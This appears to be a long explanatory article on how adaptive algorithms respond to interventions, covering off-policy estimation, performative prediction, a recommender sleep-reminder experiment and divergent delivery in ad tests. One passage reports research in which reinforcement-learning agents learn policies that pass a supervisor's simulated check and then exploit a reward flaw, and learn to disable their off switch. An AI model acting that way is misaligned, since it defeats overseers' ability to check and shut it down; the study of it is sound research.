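In the video example, the original algorithm shows A on the second night with probability 50%, and the altered one with probability 25%. Histories with A therefore get a weight of 0.25/0.50 = 0.5, and those with B get 0.75/0.50 = 1.5. Replay gives the final policy for each history, and averaging the policies with these weights gives the right answer, 26.8%, without running the altered algorithm.

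This requires overlap, meaning the original policy must sometimes have taken every action that the altered policy might take. The analyst must also know the action probabilities and the update rule. If the algorithm's state affects who arrives or how they respond in some unknown way other than through its actions, the problem with γ returns. For example, a notification system might use the ranking model's scores to decide whom to notify. Changing the ranking model would then change who opens the app, and the analyst could not tell why from the ranking logs.

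For each decision, the operator should log the inputs, the available options, the action taken, the probability of choosing it at that moment and the outcome. The log must also include who received the intervention and when. The operator should also store every version of the policy with its deployment times, along with the training code, the order and weights of the training records and the random seeds. Otherwise nobody can recompute an update with one record changed.

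The probabilities are likely to be the hardest part. A ranker that always shows the video with the highest score gives every other video a probability of zero, so there is no overlap. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) has an example that avoids this. A model predicts students' achievement, and students with lower predictions are more likely to get support, but every student has at least a fixed minimum chance of getting it and of not getting it.

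Even with perfect logs, long histories are a problem because the weights multiply. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the average squared weight is 1.25 after one round and about five billion after 100 rounds. A few histories then dominate the estimate. Bottou and colleagues discard observations with extreme weights and widen the uncertainty interval to account for them. Rege proposes letting the data respond for a limited number of rounds and then freezing the data-collection process, which leaves an error equal to the contribution of the omitted rounds. A platform that trains one model on all its users has another problem because it observes only one history of that model, however many users it has.

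### Where repeated retraining settles

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a feed places a video prominently because its predicted watch time is high, and people then watch it more. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it has the smallest possible error on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. They review a theorem showing that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the error function is suitably well behaved. A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, because a different model might have a smaller error on the data its own deployment would produce.

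Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple model of watch time:

average watch time = s + β × predicted watch time

Here s is the part of the average that does not depend on the prediction, such as the effect of the video's quality, and β is the strength of the feedback. Each retraining sets the new prediction to the latest average. If β is between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at s / (1 − β). With s = 4 minutes and β = 0.6, they settle at 10 minutes.

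Suppose a reminder lowers s by one minute. While the prediction stays at 10, watch time falls to 3 + 0.6·10 = 9 minutes, so the direct effect is −1. Retraining then lowers the prediction, the video gets a less prominent place, and watch time keeps falling until it reaches 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5 minutes. The total effect is −2.5, of which −1.5 is the adaptive response. Retraining amplifies the reminder's effect here, but with β = −0.5 it would undo a third of the direct effect.

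Hardt proves that two successive retrainings are enough to calculate β in this model. If the prediction goes from 5 to 7 to 8.2 minutes, the changes are 2 and 1.2, so β is 1.2/2 = 0.6. This works only if s and β stay constant. If the reminder starts when the operator deploys the model that predicts 7 minutes, the next prediction is 3 + 0.6·7 = 7.2, and the same calculation gives β = 0.1. The operator should estimate β before the reminder starts, though drift could still distort the estimate.

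### Testing for feedback by randomizing predictions

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a randomized test that needs no such quiet period and that an operator can run before training a model. The operator gives each case one of two predictions at random, acts on that prediction, and compares the outcomes of the two groups with a chi-squared test. At the usual 5% threshold, the test raises a false alarm about one time in twenty when predictions have no effect.

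They also derive a formula for the number of cases needed in each group. If S is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and D is the difference between them, then:

N = 3.84 × (2S − S²) / (2D²)

For rates of 10% and 12%, this gives about 1,880 cases per group. But the formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the significance threshold, so the test would detect a real difference of this size only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

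Gower-Winter and Krempl apply the test to data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right. They treat the position as the prediction and clicks as the outcome. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but none in the women's data (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000.

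The test assumes that predictions affect everyone in much the same way, that outcomes arrive without delay and that the records are accurate. If a prediction raises clicks in one group and lowers them in another, the averages may be equal, and the test will then detect no effect. A positive result is more informative, but it shows only that the algorithm's actions affect the data. It doesn't show whether retraining on those data would cancel or amplify a reminder's effect.

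### A changed policy with an unchanged outcome

A policy can change a great deal without changing the outcome, so comparing the policy before and after an intervention doesn't show how the adaptive response affected the outcome. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning*, measure changes in the policy and in the outcome separately. They copy a learning system that has stopped improving, intervene on some copies and let all the copies continue learning under matched conditions.

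Their main test uses a small grid game in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Thirty training runs had stalled. The intervention trained the agent on moves by an expert, and then each copy continued with ordinary training for 100,000 steps. The policy change in this table is the average difference in action probabilities, from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no actions in common:

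| Intervention | Policy change | Success on new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 1,000 expert moves | 0.60 | 0% |
| 10,000 expert moves | 0.72 | 22% |
| 20,000 expert moves | 0.80 | 66% |
| 20,000 moves with actions systematically swapped | 0.83 | 0% |

The swapped moves changed the policy at least as much as any other intervention but did not increase success. An operator who finds that a feed's rankings changed a lot after a reminder therefore still has to show that the new rankings affected viewing. The result comes from a single game, and because so few amounts were tested, success might begin to rise well below 10,000 moves. The differences in success are total effects because all the copies continue learning.

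Wu and colleagues come closer to isolating the adaptive response in a simulation of ants that choose routes by following pheromone. They briefly guided a few ants, either towards a route whose capacity had just increased or at random. They then swapped the pheromone maps between copies of the simulation while holding the recent traffic on each route fixed. On three networks, a map from a copy with well-aimed guidance increased later deliveries by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points compared with one from a copy with random guidance. The rule for choosing routes never changed, so the benefit must have come from the stored map. The equivalent on a video service would be to swap p(0) and p(1) while everyone keeps the reminder.

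### Learning rules that respond differently to overrides

Operators also intervene by overriding an algorithm's choices, for example by replacing the next video with a break screen. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study such overrides in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns by trial and error to earn reward. They show that the algorithm's response depends on its learning rule.

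The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Langlois and Everitt add a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the algorithm's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Without overrides, P is the policy's probability of choosing a.

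Many algorithms learn a number Q(s, a), the reward they can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step they move this number towards

reward + discount × Q(next state, next action)

The algorithms differ in which next action they use here:

- **Q-learning** uses the action with the highest Q, even if an override would prevent it. It converges to the policy that would be best if there were no overrides.
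- **Virtual Sarsa** draws the next action from its own policy, before any override, and converges to the same policy as Q-learning.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that actually happened. If it converges, it steers away from states where overrides will reduce its reward, but it ignores overrides of the action it is choosing now.
- **Evolution strategies** do not use this update. They try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most, so they search for the best policy given the overrides.

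The convergence proofs for Q-learning and the two versions of Sarsa assume that the algorithm stores a separate number for every state-action pair and tries each pair infinitely often. Large recommenders do neither, so the proofs do not directly apply to them.

In one small example, an agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in both places it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper completion earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, with the same result every time:

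| Algorithm | Where it goes | Policy in simulation | Policy in reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (aborted) | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 3 |

Evolution strategies produced a policy that passes the check and then exploits the flaw. This required no plan to deceive the supervisor, because policies that did this received more reward.

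An algorithm that ignores overrides is easier to supervise, but it also ignores other changes to its actions, including ones it should avoid. In another test, a bottle of whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to avoid it. When the agent could disable its own off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, and the other two learned to disable it.

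For a feed with break screens, what the algorithm learns therefore depends on how the training code values the next state. If the code uses the video the algorithm would have chosen, the algorithm may learn as though the break screens did not exist. If it uses the break screen that people saw, the algorithm may learn to avoid whatever leads to one. The operator should log both the action the algorithm chose and the action that replaced it.

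## A sleep-reminder experiment that raised late-night viewing

Bedtime reminders on one of China's largest short-video platforms raised viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. by 14.75%. Luo and colleagues analysed the reminder campaign as a randomized experiment and followed the users for eight weeks after it ended. They conclude that the recommender learned from the campaign and kept serving a more engaging feed. The evidence that viewing rose is strong, but the evidence that the recommender caused the rise is weaker.

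### How the campaign worked

The platform has more than 400 million daily users and shows the average user about 400 videos a day, one at a time and full screen. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded clips, generally under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the treatment group and the rest to the control group. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, when a treated user had the app open between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking algorithm added a constant to the score of every reminder clip. This made a clip more likely to appear in the feed but did not guarantee it. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. The intervention was therefore a small change in ranking that replaced one video with another, unlike a pop-up or a locked screen.

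Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day. During the campaign, 18.48% of the treatment group and 2.26% of the control group received at least one reminder clip. Control users received them because the ordinary ranking sometimes picked the clips too.

About a third of the sample never opened the app at night that week, so the boost could not reach them. Among these people, total use was the same in both groups, as expected. The campaign could have affected who stayed off the app at night, so Luo and colleagues repeated the check with people who had not used it at night in the week before the campaign. They again found no effect on total use. Night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, which is the only sign of the campaign's intended effect and is significant only at the 10% level.

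### Viewing during and after the campaign

In the daily data for the campaign week, night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Weekly totals give slightly smaller figures for that week and show how the effects faded:

| Week | Night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 2 | +6.1% | +0.8% |
| 3 | +6.0% | +1.0% |
| 4 | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 5 | +4.4% | +0.9% |
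| 6 | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 7 | +4.2% | not significant |
| 8 | +3.6% | not significant |

The night effect is significant at the 1% level in every week. The evidence on total use after the campaign is weaker, since the estimates for weeks 1, 2 and 6 are significant only at the 10% level. Live-stream viewing, which the boost did not apply to, showed no significant change in any week.

The standard errors in the daily analysis look too small. Each group contributes 800,000 user-days, and the published standard error of 0.0016 standard deviations is what 800,000 independent observations per group would give. But one person's eight days are not independent. In the worst case, where each person behaves the same way on all eight days, the correct standard errors are √8, or about 2.8, times as large. The night effect is then about 13 times its standard error instead of 36, and the effect on total use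 is about 4.5 times its standard error instead of about 13. Both are still far too large to be due to chance. The weekly analysis avoids this problem because it has one observation per person.

Most treated users never saw a reminder, so the effect on those who did must be much larger than the average. Luo and colleagues estimate it by dividing the difference in use between the groups by the difference in exposure, which is 16.22 percentage points. This gives a 93% increase in night use, but that figure is too high because it is relative to the average for the whole sample, including the third who had no night use. Relative to the average among people who did open the app at night, the increase is about 61%. The people who saw a clip probably used the app at night more than that average, which would make the percentage lower still. The effect is nevertheless large for one clip of less than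 thirty seconds.

### Forced exploration and the inaction zone

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what they call forced exploration. A recommender learns about people's tastes from the videos it shows them. If it underestimates someone's interest in a category, it rarely shows that category, so it collects little evidence that would correct the mistake. The boost made it show videos it would otherwise have left out. People watched them, and the recommender updated its estimates of their interests.

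Their model makes this precise. Let θ be the share of celebrity-related videos that would suit a group of users best, and m the recommender's current estimate of θ, which is also the share it serves. After new data arrive, the estimate moves part of the way towards the truth:

new m = (1 − ω)·m + ω·θ

The weight ω is larger when the new data are more informative relative to the recommender's prior information. Updating the policy has a cost, so the recommender changes the feed only if the estimate has moved by more than a threshold. Luo and colleagues call the range within this threshold the inaction zone.

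Suppose that θ is 10%, m is 4% and the threshold is 2 percentage points. Ordinary viewing is not very informative, so take ω = 0.2. The estimate moves by 1.2 points, which is below the threshold, so the feed stays at 4%. With the boost, take ω = 0.6. The estimate moves by 3.6 points, which is above the threshold, so the feed goes to 7.6% and stays there when the boost ends. A feed closer to people's tastes gets more viewing, both during the campaign and afterwards.

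The model shows how a brief intervention could have a lasting effect, but it assumes the most important step, that the boost produces more informative data than ordinary viewing does. In the experiment, the boost added one clip to the record of someone who already sees hundreds of videos a day. The threshold is also a simplification. Luo and colleagues do not treat it as something an engineer could find in the platform's code, and many recommenders retrain on a fixed schedule regardless of the size of the change. The cutoff for entering the feed may be a more natural reason for recommendations to stay the same, since a video whose score rises from far below the cutoff to just below it is still not shown to anyone.

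In Luo and colleagues' model, the boost raises viewing immediately, before any update, because the clips suit people's tastes better than the videos they replace. The direct effect is therefore already positive, and the adaptive response adds to it. They call their result an "algorithmic nudge reversal", in which the recommender overturns the intended effect of a reminder, but their model has no initial drop in viewing to overturn. The experiment does not show whether people would have gone to bed earlier if the recommender had learned nothing.

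### What the feed served and what people watched

Luo and colleagues had no access to the recommender's parameters, so they looked for signs of learning in what it served. They start from an identity:

videos played = videos recommended × conversion rate

The conversion rate is the share of recommended videos that a person plays. If someone goes from playing 5 gaming videos a day to playing 6, the feed may have recommended 24 instead of 20 at the same conversion rate of 25%, which would suggest that the feed changed. Or the feed may have still recommended 20 while the conversion rate rose to 30%, which would suggest that the person changed.

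They applied this to 38 content categories, scoring each one on how closely it was related to celebrity entertainment. The score was based on how often the category had appeared before the experiment in the feeds of people with a strong interest in celebrities. They then plotted the campaign's effects against this score.

Among recommended videos, categories closely related to celebrity content gained share and distant ones lost share, with a slope of 797 and a p-value below 0.001. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and the share of anime was 2.5% higher, while books were 2.4% lower and cars 1.8% lower. These relative differences are small in absolute terms. The gaming increase was roughly one more recommended video a day.

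Conversion rates rose in almost every category, but the rise was not clearly related to celebrity content (slope 153, p = 0.23). Luo and colleagues infer that the recommender had both shifted the mix of categories and become better at picking videos within each one.

They use these results, with others, to argue against explanations in which only people changed:

| Finding | Explanation it weakens |
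|---|---|
| No effect on people who never opened the app at night | A faulty assignment, or groups that differed from the start |
| Night use stayed higher for eight weeks | Novelty, or a message that people soon forget |
| Recommended shares changed in many categories | Interest in the reminder clips alone |
| Live-stream viewing did not change | A stronger attachment to the whole platform |
| Conversion rates did not follow relatedness to celebrity content | Clips that worked as advertisements for celebrity content |
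| Celebrity recommendations rose most among people who had received a moderate amount before | A reminder effect that is the same for everyone |

The live-stream result is weaker than it looks, because live viewing could have risen by the same percentage as total use, 2.1%, without the test detecting it. In the weekly data for the campaign week, the estimated effect on live viewing is +0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2% to +3%.

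### How far the conversion-rate test goes

The case against the advertising explanation depends on one slope being significant and the other not. Comparing their significance doesn't test whether the slopes differ. As the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in a blog post, *the difference* (2005), two results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold without differing significantly from each other. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this error as very common.

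The published figures allow a rough test of whether the two slopes differ. With 38 categories, the two p-values imply standard errors of about 204 for the first slope and 125 for the second. The difference between the estimated slopes is 645, with a standard error of about 239 if the estimates are independent, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The estimates probably aren't independent, because they come from the same users and categories, but even the least favourable correlation gives a p-value of about 0.05. The slopes therefore probably differ. However, these calculations treat the categories as independent of each other, which they aren't, because a rise in one category's share forces a fall in others.

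The evidence also falls well short of showing that the second slope is zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −100 to 400, so conversion rates may rise with relatedness half as steeply as recommendations do.

A more serious problem is that a recommender can behave like the thermostat described earlier. If the clips did work as advertisements, and people came to want more celebrity-related videos, a recommender that serves more of whatever people play would add such videos until the extra ones were no more popular than the alternatives. The conversion rate would return to about where it was, and the increased demand would show up in the recommended share, much as the new picture's appeal showed up in the bids. So a change in people's tastes would also produce the pattern that Luo and colleagues found, if the recommender kept up with it.

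Another, smaller limitation is that the identity holds for one person on one day but not for the published averages. Control users received an average of 17.47 gaming videos a day and played 6.51, or 37% of them, yet the average conversion rate for gaming is about 20%. The figures probably differ because an average of individual rates gives light users as much weight as heavy ones. Multiplying the published averages therefore can't correctly divide the extra viewing between recommendations and conversion.

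### Whether the serving policy changed

Luo and colleagues observed the recommendations, which can change because retraining alters the rule or because the same rule receives a different viewing history. Only a change to the rule is an adaptive response. They say the platform bases its ranking on each person's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the person's tastes, inferred from past viewing. New embeddings are part of the rule if retraining produces them, but inputs to it if a fixed formula computes them from the latest views.

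Extra night sessions could also change the mix of recommended videos without the algorithm learning anything or changing its ranking rule. The ranking depends on the time of day, so the feed at 3 a.m. may well contain more games and fewer property listings than the feed at noon. People who stay up later would then receive more gaming videos on average. Comparing recommendations made at the same hour would settle this.

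The timing of the shift in the mix suggests that night sessions do not fully explain it. If they did, the shift should have shrunk as the extra night use fell, which it did by half after the campaign week and then further. But the increase in the gaming share was 3.85% in the campaign week and 3.89% over the next eight weeks.

That steadiness could also mean that the treatment group happened to contain more gaming fans from the beginning. The balance tests cover demographics and usage, but not tastes. With 100,000 people in each group, though, a chance difference of almost 4% would be surprising. Luo and colleagues also looked at the first video of each session on the first day, before the clips could have had much influence, and report no systematic movement in the categories. This makes an initial difference less likely, although comparing the two groups' recommendations in the week before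 the campaign would be more convincing.

The celebrity category fits the forced-exploration account rather poorly. The boost gave the recommender direct evidence about celebrity clips, so that category should have gained most. Its recommended share rose by 1.5% in the campaign week and by only 0.6% afterwards, which puts it eighth of the 38 categories, well behind games, astrology and anime. If the 16% of users whom the boost exposed account for the whole shift, their gaming share rose by about 24% and their celebrity share by less than 4%. Luo and colleagues can reply that the system updates its general estimate of a user's tastes, and that people who like celebrities also tend to watch these other categories. But it would then be odd for exposure to celebrity clips to raise the gaming share so much more than the celebrity share.

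For the last piece of evidence, Luo and colleagues divided users into five equal groups by how much celebrity content they had received before the campaign. They expected the largest changes in the middle, among people whose interest the recommender had detected but not yet measured well. From the group that had received the most celebrity content to the group that had received the least, the share of celebrity videos changed by −0.05%, +1.13%, +1.71%, +0.62% and +0.62%.

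The pattern has the expected shape, but none of the four groups differs significantly from the first. The share of celebrity videos is 0.0003 higher in the second and third groups than in the first, with standard errors of 0.0002. This analysis also uses user-days, so the true standard errors are probably larger. When Luo and colleagues count only the first 20 videos each day, the two middle effects fall to 0.57% and 0.85%, and the effects for the last two groups turn slightly negative. The comparison adds very little to the case for forced exploration.

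### Habits that outlast the campaign

After 6 May the treatment group no longer received boosted reminders, but their feeds may still have reflected the campaign. Their viewing in the following weeks approximates Y(0, p(1)), the outcome without a reminder on a feed that had learned from reminders, and the control group's approximates Y(0, p(0)). The difference between the groups in those weeks would measure the effect of the changed policy alone.

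This works only if people's own habits had returned to normal. Someone who spent a week watching until 3 a.m. may still be awake at 3 a.m. in the following weeks, whatever the feed shows. Any such carryover would account for part of the lasting 3.6% to 6.9% increase in night use, and the experiment cannot show how much.

Other researchers have found lasting effects of about this size and attributed them to habit. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers paid American adults for three weeks to use social media less. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower, about a fifth of the original effect. In the sleep-reminder experiment, about a third of the night effect remained after six weeks and a quarter after eight.

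*Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with an English-reading app for children in India that supports the same conclusion. About half of roughly 10,000 children entered a contest with books as prizes. In the 12 weeks after it ended, with no further incentive, they read 75% more stories than the control group. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as the formation of a reading habit.

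Researchers at Google made the same kind of comparison into a standard method, described in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). After a long test of two versions of the search ads, both groups get the same version for a while. Any difference that remains must come from what the groups experienced during the test, and the researchers attribute it to people having learned to give ads more or less attention. Partly because of such measurements, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

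So a difference that persists after the treatment ends counts as habit in three of these studies and as algorithmic learning in the fourth. On a personalized service it can be both, because two people on the same version no longer see the same content. The social media study also has this problem, because several of the apps rank their content with learning algorithms, and people who used the apps less also gave those algorithms less data to learn from.

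*Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in a related Google design that runs during the test. One group gets the new version every day. A second group, drawn afresh each day from people who normally see the old version, gets the new version for that day only. Both groups see the new version on the day of the comparison, so any difference between them is meant to measure what people have learned from long exposure. The paper shows that this estimate is biased when the system personalizes. Separating what people learned from what the system learned requires an experiment that intervenes in the personalization.

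The sleep-reminder experiment had no group whose feed stayed frozen at its pre-campaign policy, so nobody can compare people with the same recent experience and different policies. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, not change their mix of viewing across 38 categories. This is a reasonable argument that habit isn't the complete explanation. But the rise in night use and the change in the mix are separate findings, and habit could explain much of the rise while the recommender explains the change in the mix.

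### Leakage between the groups

Both groups used the same recommender, which trains on everybody's data, so the campaign may have changed the control group's feeds too. Luo and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because it would move the control group in the same direction as the treatment group and so narrow the gap between them.

They also expect the leakage to be small. Only a tenth of users were in the treatment group, and the boost affected at most one in 400 of a treated user's daily recommendations. The platform updates its models in batches, so one group's behaviour can affect the other only after a delay. And each user's embedding depends mainly on their own viewing.

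Leakage plausibly narrows the measured gap, since a video that becomes popular with treated users would probably rank higher for everyone. If it does, the gap is a lower bound on the campaign's whole effect on treated users, including any new habit of staying up late. Luo and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds on the effect of the recommender's adaptation, but that doesn't follow, because the recommender's share of the whole effect could still be smaller than the measured gap.

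## Advertising experiments in which each arm reaches a different audience

In the sleep-reminder experiment, the ranking algorithm decided who in the treatment group saw a reminder, but this did not bias the comparison because Luo and colleagues compared everyone in the two groups. Advertising platforms also offer randomized tests of two ads, but these usually count outcomes only among people who saw one of the ads. The algorithm picks those people separately for each ad, so the two audiences can differ even though eligibility for each ad was random, a problem researchers call divergent delivery.

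### How an auction sorts people

Each time a person is about to see an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at them. On Meta's platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram, the ad with the highest total value wins, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025). Total value combines the advertiser's bid with a relevance score. Machine-learning models produce this score by predicting how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy, and how good the person will find the ad.

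In a simplified auction, an ad's value is its bid times the predicted chance of a click. Suppose a landscaping company bids $2 per click for each of two ads, one about beautiful gardens and one about saving water. Anna follows environmental groups, so the model predicts a 3% chance that she clicks the water ad and a 1% chance that she clicks the beauty ad. For Ben, who posts craft projects, the predictions are reversed. The best rival ad is worth 4 cents for either of them. If Anna is randomly assigned to the water ad, she sees it, because it is worth 6 cents. If she is assigned to the beauty ad, which is worth 2 cents, she sees the rival ad instead. Randomizing thousands of such people puts roughly equal numbers of people like Anna and people like Ben in each arm, but only those like Anna see the water ad and only those like Ben see the beauty ad.

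Some of this sorting can happen without any learning during the test. A model that is fixed at launch can still score two pictures differently, and by the definition used so far, this fast response is part of the direct effect. The model can also update its scores for each ad as clicks come in, and any further shift in the audiences that this causes is an adaptive response. Platforms report only the combined result of the two responses.

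### How the better ad can lose

Divergent delivery can make the weaker ad look stronger. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, imagine an audience of "Poets" and "Quants" and two ads, one based on words and one on numbers. An ad's lift is the extra response that comes from seeing it. Let the lifts here be extra sign-ups per 1,000 people who see the ad:

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
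|---|---|---|
| Lift among Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Lift among Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of Quants among people who saw the ad | 42% | 74% |
| Overall lift | 20.0 | 23.5 |

The overall lifts are weighted averages. For the Words ad, 0.58·12 + 0.42·31 = 20.0, and for the Numbers ad, 0.26·8 + 0.74·29 = 23.5. The Words ad works better on both Poets and Quants but has the lower overall lift, which statisticians call a Simpson's reversal. This happens because Quants respond more to either ad and the algorithm showed them the Numbers ad more often.

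The Words ad would have won by 3.2 if both ads had reached its audience, and by 2.5 if both had reached the Numbers ad's audience. The difference in audiences therefore accounts for −6.7 or −6.1, depending on the order of calculation, as with the reminder and the retrained feed. The experimenter can't calculate these figures because the platform doesn't report who is a Poet and who is a Quant.

Braun and Schwartz argue that such reversals are more likely inside a test than outside it. In an ordinary campaign, the algorithm might soon stop showing the Numbers ad. A test forces it to keep showing that ad, so it targets the people who respond to the ad best, the Quants.

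Their explanation separates eligibility for an ad from exposure to it. Each person has four potential outcomes instead of two:

Y(A, seen), Y(A, not seen), Y(B, seen), Y(B, not seen)

The two "not seen" outcomes should be equal, since eligibility for an ad doesn't affect someone who never sees it. For one person, the difference between the ads' effects is therefore Y(A, seen) − Y(B, seen). But the lottery determines only which ad a person is eligible for, and the algorithm determines whether they see it. The average outcomes for those who saw A and those who saw B describe different people, so subtracting one from the other does not give the average difference between the ads' effects for any group.

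Braun and Schwartz encountered the problem in 2018, when they helped the City of Detroit test recruitment ads on Facebook. Twelve ads combined three jobs with different headlines and texts, and two more were public service announcements for local charities. The ads could be shown to anyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall, except people in Canada. Over three weeks, 96,150 people saw them.

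The ads for domestic violence officers pictured mostly women, and the ads for patrol officers had a man in the foreground. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the domestic violence ads and 47.4% of those who saw the patrol ads. This gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it is wider when measured by impressions, the number of times an ad appeared. Women received about 58% of the impressions for the domestic violence ads and 48% for the patrol ads. Reweighting the results could correct for the difference in gender, but the algorithm uses much more information than gender, and the platform keeps most of it private.

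### Withholding the ad at the last moment

A Lift test instead measures what a campaign achieves compared with no campaign. Early tests of this kind showed the control group a public service announcement as a placebo. But the algorithm treats the announcement as another ad and shows it to a different audience from the campaign's. In Detroit, women were 57.0% of the people who saw an announcement about school attendance and 50.8% of those who saw one for a youth sports league, so the two placebos would have produced different control groups.

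Meta's Lift tests avoid this by sending the control group through the same delivery process as the test group. The campaign's ads enter the auctions for both groups, and the same models score them. If one of these ads wins the auction for a control user, the system removes it just before display and shows the runner-up. The control group therefore includes people the algorithm would have shown the ad, and they see what they would have seen without the campaign.

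The idea resembles "ghost ads", which Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer proposed in 2017. The platform records when it would have shown the advertiser's ad to someone in the control group. According to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), Google adopted the method and cut the cost of experiments by an order of magnitude, partly because advertisers no longer had to pay for placebo ads.

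Google and Meta count different people in their ad tests. As *Close Enough* (2022) explains, Google compares people who saw the ad with control users whom a simulated auction predicts would have seen it. Meta includes everyone for whom the ad entered at least one auction, even if it lost. This dilutes the measured effect. If a quarter of these people see the ad and it produces 8 extra purchases per 1,000 viewers, the test will show 2 extra per 1,000 people counted. The advantage is that seeing the ad can't affect whether someone is counted, because each person enters the test at their first auction, before they can have seen it.

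Both groups also face the same serving policy, which has been learning from the campaign. A Lift test is therefore closer to measuring the reminder's effect under the retrained feed than under the original one.

Running a Lift test on each ad does not make two ads comparable. The Detroit test had a no-ad control group for every ad, and the audiences still differed between ads. In the example with Poets and Quants, two perfect Lift tests would measure lifts of 20.0 and 23.5. Each lift is correct for its own audience, but the difference between them does not show which ad is more persuasive.

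### Imbalance in Meta's own records

Burtch and colleagues measured how often the arms of a test reach different audiences, using data that outsiders can't see. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. For each test, they compared the arms' audiences on 14 ordinary characteristics, such as age, gender and number of friends, and on the 72 numbers in the embedding that Meta's ad-ranking system uses to describe each user. Their main measure is the standardized difference, which is the gap between two audiences' averages divided by the standard deviation within the audiences.

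In 3,204 Lift tests from spring 2025, only 0.16% of the standardized differences between test and control groups exceeded 0.2. About 5% of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, as expected from chance alone. In 181,890 A/B tests, which compare ads or campaigns without a no-ad control group, 22% of the standardized differences exceeded 0.2 and 25% were statistically significant.

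The 22% probably overstates the true imbalance, because the analysis used a 10% sample of impressions and included tests with as few as 30 sampled impressions per arm. In a test that small, chance alone would push a standardized difference above 0.2 about 44% of the time. Lift tests averaged almost five million users, so they had hardly any such noise. But the significance tests, which account for sample size, also show clear imbalance in the A/B tests.

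Many advertisers also give the two arms different budgets, audiences or objectives on purpose. Burtch and colleagues therefore selected tests in which both arms had the same objective, then those that also had the same audience, budget and bidding. These are the shares of standardized differences above 0.2:

| Objective | Same objective | Same audience, budget and bidding too | Tests in the last group |
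|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 12% | 5% | 612 |
| Conversions, such as purchases | 17% | 14% | 8,173 |
| Leads | 22% | 23% | 1,227 |
| Engagement | 24% | 28% | 20,865 |
| Traffic to a website | 26% | 29% | 16,035 |

Matching the audience and budget reduced the imbalance for awareness campaigns, and slightly for conversion campaigns, but not for the other three kinds. This makes sense if most of the sorting comes from the algorithm's predictions of who will respond. An awareness campaign is optimized to reach as many people as possible, so those predictions matter less.

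### Settings that leave little room for sorting

Burtch and colleagues then narrowed the awareness tests further to those in which each arm had a single still image, because people's reactions to videos can more easily feed back into delivery. They also required almost no repeat impressions, since budget pacing can show two ads at different times of day and so repeat them to different people. Only three tests in the main sample met all the conditions. None of their standardized differences exceeded 0.2, and about 5% were statistically significant.

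A search of the previous two years found 17 more tests. Again about 5% of the differences were significant, and 2.8% exceeded 0.2. In eight of the 17 tests, click rates differed significantly between ads, so comparing ads that worked equally well does not fully explain the balance.

In the last case, one of the researchers had built the test to these specifications. Five ads ran for four days, only in the Facebook news feed, with a limit of one impression per person per week. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in a 1% sample of the test's 1.8 million impressions. That sample has about 3,600 impressions per ad, enough to detect a gender gap the size of Detroit's almost every time.

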